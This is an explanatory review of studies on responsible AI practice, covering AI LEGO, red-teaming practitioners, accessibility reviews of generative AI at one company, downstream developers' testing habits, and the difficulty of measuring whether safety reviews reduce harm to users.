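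The tools often don't fit practitioners' work. More than 100 papers describe guidelines too abstract to use, or software that examines a finished model's output but doesn't help with earlier decisions. People who build conversational products want to test whole dialogues for emotional manipulation, an inappropriate tone or a persona that changes halfway through. Standard fairness toolkits can't do this because they were designed for systems that sort things into categories.

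Red teaming has a similar weakness. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia and Oguine (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or evaluate collections of hostile prompts. They concluded that the way these practitioners think about risk leads them to overlook the context, the type of interaction and the particular user. Whether a chatbot's remark about a past crisis is kind or cruel depends on all three.

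Companies tend to consult outsiders late and superficially. They increasingly involve users, but mostly through user researchers and after the main features are finished, when users can report faults but can't shape the design. Attempts to involve specialists have failed because the budget was too small or the specialists weren't free before the deadline. Some developers can't show clinicians the relevant data for privacy reasons. Contractors who label training data often have no way to report biased instructions. A few companies have review boards with outside members, but the boards often lack clear authority, as OpenAI's wellbeing council does.

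These counts of papers measure how often researchers mention a problem, not how much damage it does. Still, the same complaints come from different companies and years, so they are unlikely to reflect just a few unhappy employees.

### AI LEGO

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to solve part of the problem with *AI LEGO*, a web tool for teams still planning a product. They first interviewed eight practitioners and found that engineers' plans were often too technical for designers and product managers to question.

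In AI LEGO, the engineer describes the plan in blocks, one for each stage of development, such as collecting data or testing. A colleague then opens each block and answers a question about it, for example whether the planned measures are enough to judge success. The full version also uses GPT-4 to invent people the product might affect and simulate their concerns.

To test the tool, the researchers formed six teams, each with an AI developer, a product manager and a designer. Each developer planned three systems based on real AI failures, with the names removed, using a different tool for each system. The product manager and designer then reviewed the plans separately, spending about 15 minutes on each. For comparison, one of the three tools was Google Docs with a table from Microsoft's guide to modelling harms.

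| Tool | Average number of problems each reviewer found | Median likelihood of the harms, from 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Google Docs with the harms table | 1.9 | 2 |
| AI LEGO with questions only | 3.7 | 3 |
| AI LEGO with questions and invented people | 5.6 | 3.25 |

A question for every stage will naturally produce more answers than a freer form, as guide words do in a HAZOP, but the likelihood ratings suggest that the extra answers weren't trivial. Two of the researchers, who didn't know which tool had produced each answer, rated the harms found with the stage-by-stage questions as more likely. They found no significant difference in severity, though with only 12 reviewers, the test could have missed a small one.

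The team members were strangers who never met to discuss the plans, and nobody built the systems. The experiment therefore can't show whether an engineer facing a launch deadline would have accepted the objections. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed developers would cooperate. Some participants also questioned how realistic the invented people were. A team that relied on them might mistake GPT-4's output for input from real users.

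### Disability at one company

*Accessibility People, You Go Work on That Thing of Yours over There* (Moharana, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) is based on interviews with 25 people at a large technology company about how their work on generative AI affects disabled users. The company is unnamed, but all six authors were researchers there, and five list Google as their employer.

The company had two sets of launch requirements. Its accessibility rules were old and detailed, and covered things like captions. Its responsible AI rules were newer and vaguer, and were changing while the interviews took place. Some problems didn't clearly belong to either set. One manager described a model that drew an angry old man in a wheelchair when asked for a picture of a disabled person. The accessibility rules covered buttons and menus rather than generated images, and the responsible AI reviews concentrated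 on race and gender.

The two sets of rules could also conflict. One team wanted to launch a feature that describes pictures to blind people and answers their questions about them. A safety filter blocked descriptions of sexual and other inappropriate pictures, as the responsible AI policy required. A safety analyst objected that this gave blind users less access than sighted users, who could see the same pictures, and thought the team should go against the policy. Reviewers who look only for harmful output would probably miss this problem, because to them the filter would appear to be working.

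It was unclear which problems affecting disabled people should block a launch. One analyst described the test as "does this look extra bad to me? Okay, let me flag it". Experts who could have helped had often moved in a reorganisation or lost their jobs. One team panicked when it discovered late that its voice product lacked the captions the company required.

A manager on a new AI product found that nobody was responsible for accessibility, so she did the job informally for about six months, until the company agreed to pay for more help. Deng and colleagues associate this kind of improvised advocacy with earlier years, but her company had formal rules and reviewers.

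Some safeguards also kept disabled people out of the research. A user researcher wanted to study people who use assistive devices, but approval took so long that the team moved on and the study never took place. In ordinary user tests, one team aimed for 10% of participants to have a disability, so a group of 20 would include only two people to represent every kind of disability.

The interviews cover one company, usually with one person from each team, so nobody could confirm or dispute the accounts. One participant volunteered for the study specifically to say that the company needed to do better. The study is good evidence that these failures occur, but not of how common they are.

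### Building on other companies' models

Many consumer products run on another company's model, as FoloToy's teddy bear did. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) studied the developers of such products in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*. They analysed interviews with 16 developers, surveyed 86 more, and compared the answers with 874 incidents from a public database of AI failures.

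Of the 16 interviewees, 14 described testing for failures, but only five described studying the model's known risks at the start, and three described working out who might be especially sensitive to mistakes. Others may have taken these steps without mentioning them. The survey doesn't show how common early assessment was, because it mainly covered practices that at least half of the interviewees had mentioned. Testing ranged from combining automatic scores with human judgement to trying a few random questions.

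Some developers trusted the model maker's name instead of checking the model themselves. One said of choosing Meta's models, "You don't really need to think too much about the ethical side". This trust is risky because the model maker doesn't know what the product is for. For example, OpenAI can test how GPT-4o talks to adults, but only the toy company knows that it is putting the model in a toy bear for a three-year-old.

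Collecting users' feedback about failures was the least common practice in the survey, and about 13% of respondents never did it. Some open-source developers release their software "as is" and rarely look at what users report, so they lack the monitoring between stages that makes a staged release useful.

Developers also rated irresponsible or unintended use of their software as the least important of eight concerns, yet it played a part in 31% of the incidents. They still gave it 4.2 out of 5, and no concern scored above 4.6, so the mismatch is smaller than the ranking suggests. The database relies on news coverage and includes products such as self-driving cars, so it is only a rough guide to what goes wrong with a chatbot.

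The developers complained most strongly about having too few staff and about poor documentation of the models they use. A model maker could fix the documentation fairly easily by publishing which uses it has tested and which it hasn't.

### Whether users are harmed less

*A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) examined 37 publications that evaluated 27 tools. It distinguishes a tool's usability, or how easily people can use it, from its effectiveness, or whether it has the effect its makers want. Most of the publications tested usability with a few people in a laboratory and didn't examine whether the tool changed how companies develop AI.

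In *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025) reviewed 226 tools and found that only 36.3% came with any evidence that their makers had checked whether they were usable or effective, even when hypothetical case studies counted as checks. AI LEGO's makers did better than most by comparing how many problems people found, but that comparison doesn't show whether finding the problems protected anyone.

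None of the studies in this section measured whether safety reviews reduced harm to users. The closest evidence elsewhere comes from tests of chatbot responses, such as OpenAI's figures on sycophancy and the before-and-after tests of ChatGPT for Teens. These tests don't measure what happened to users, and they can't separate the effect of a review from the effects of other changes. Behm's study of construction deaths has a similar limitation.

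The month-long trial by OpenAI and MIT showed that users' outcomes can be measured. It randomly assigned people to different versions of ChatGPT and measured their loneliness and dependence. Detecting a change in rare injuries would take far more people. Suppose a feature seriously harms one user in 100,000 and a review would halve that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a company would need about 4.7 million users with the reviewed version and the same number without it. If it heard about only one case in ten, it would need about 47 million in each group.

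The largest chatbots have enough users for an experiment, but deliberately giving half of them an unreviewed feature would be hard to defend. A company could instead introduce a new review step to its product teams at different times, in random order, and compare the serious complaints about their features. Teams still waiting for the new step would keep their existing reviews, so the study wouldn't reduce anyone's protection.
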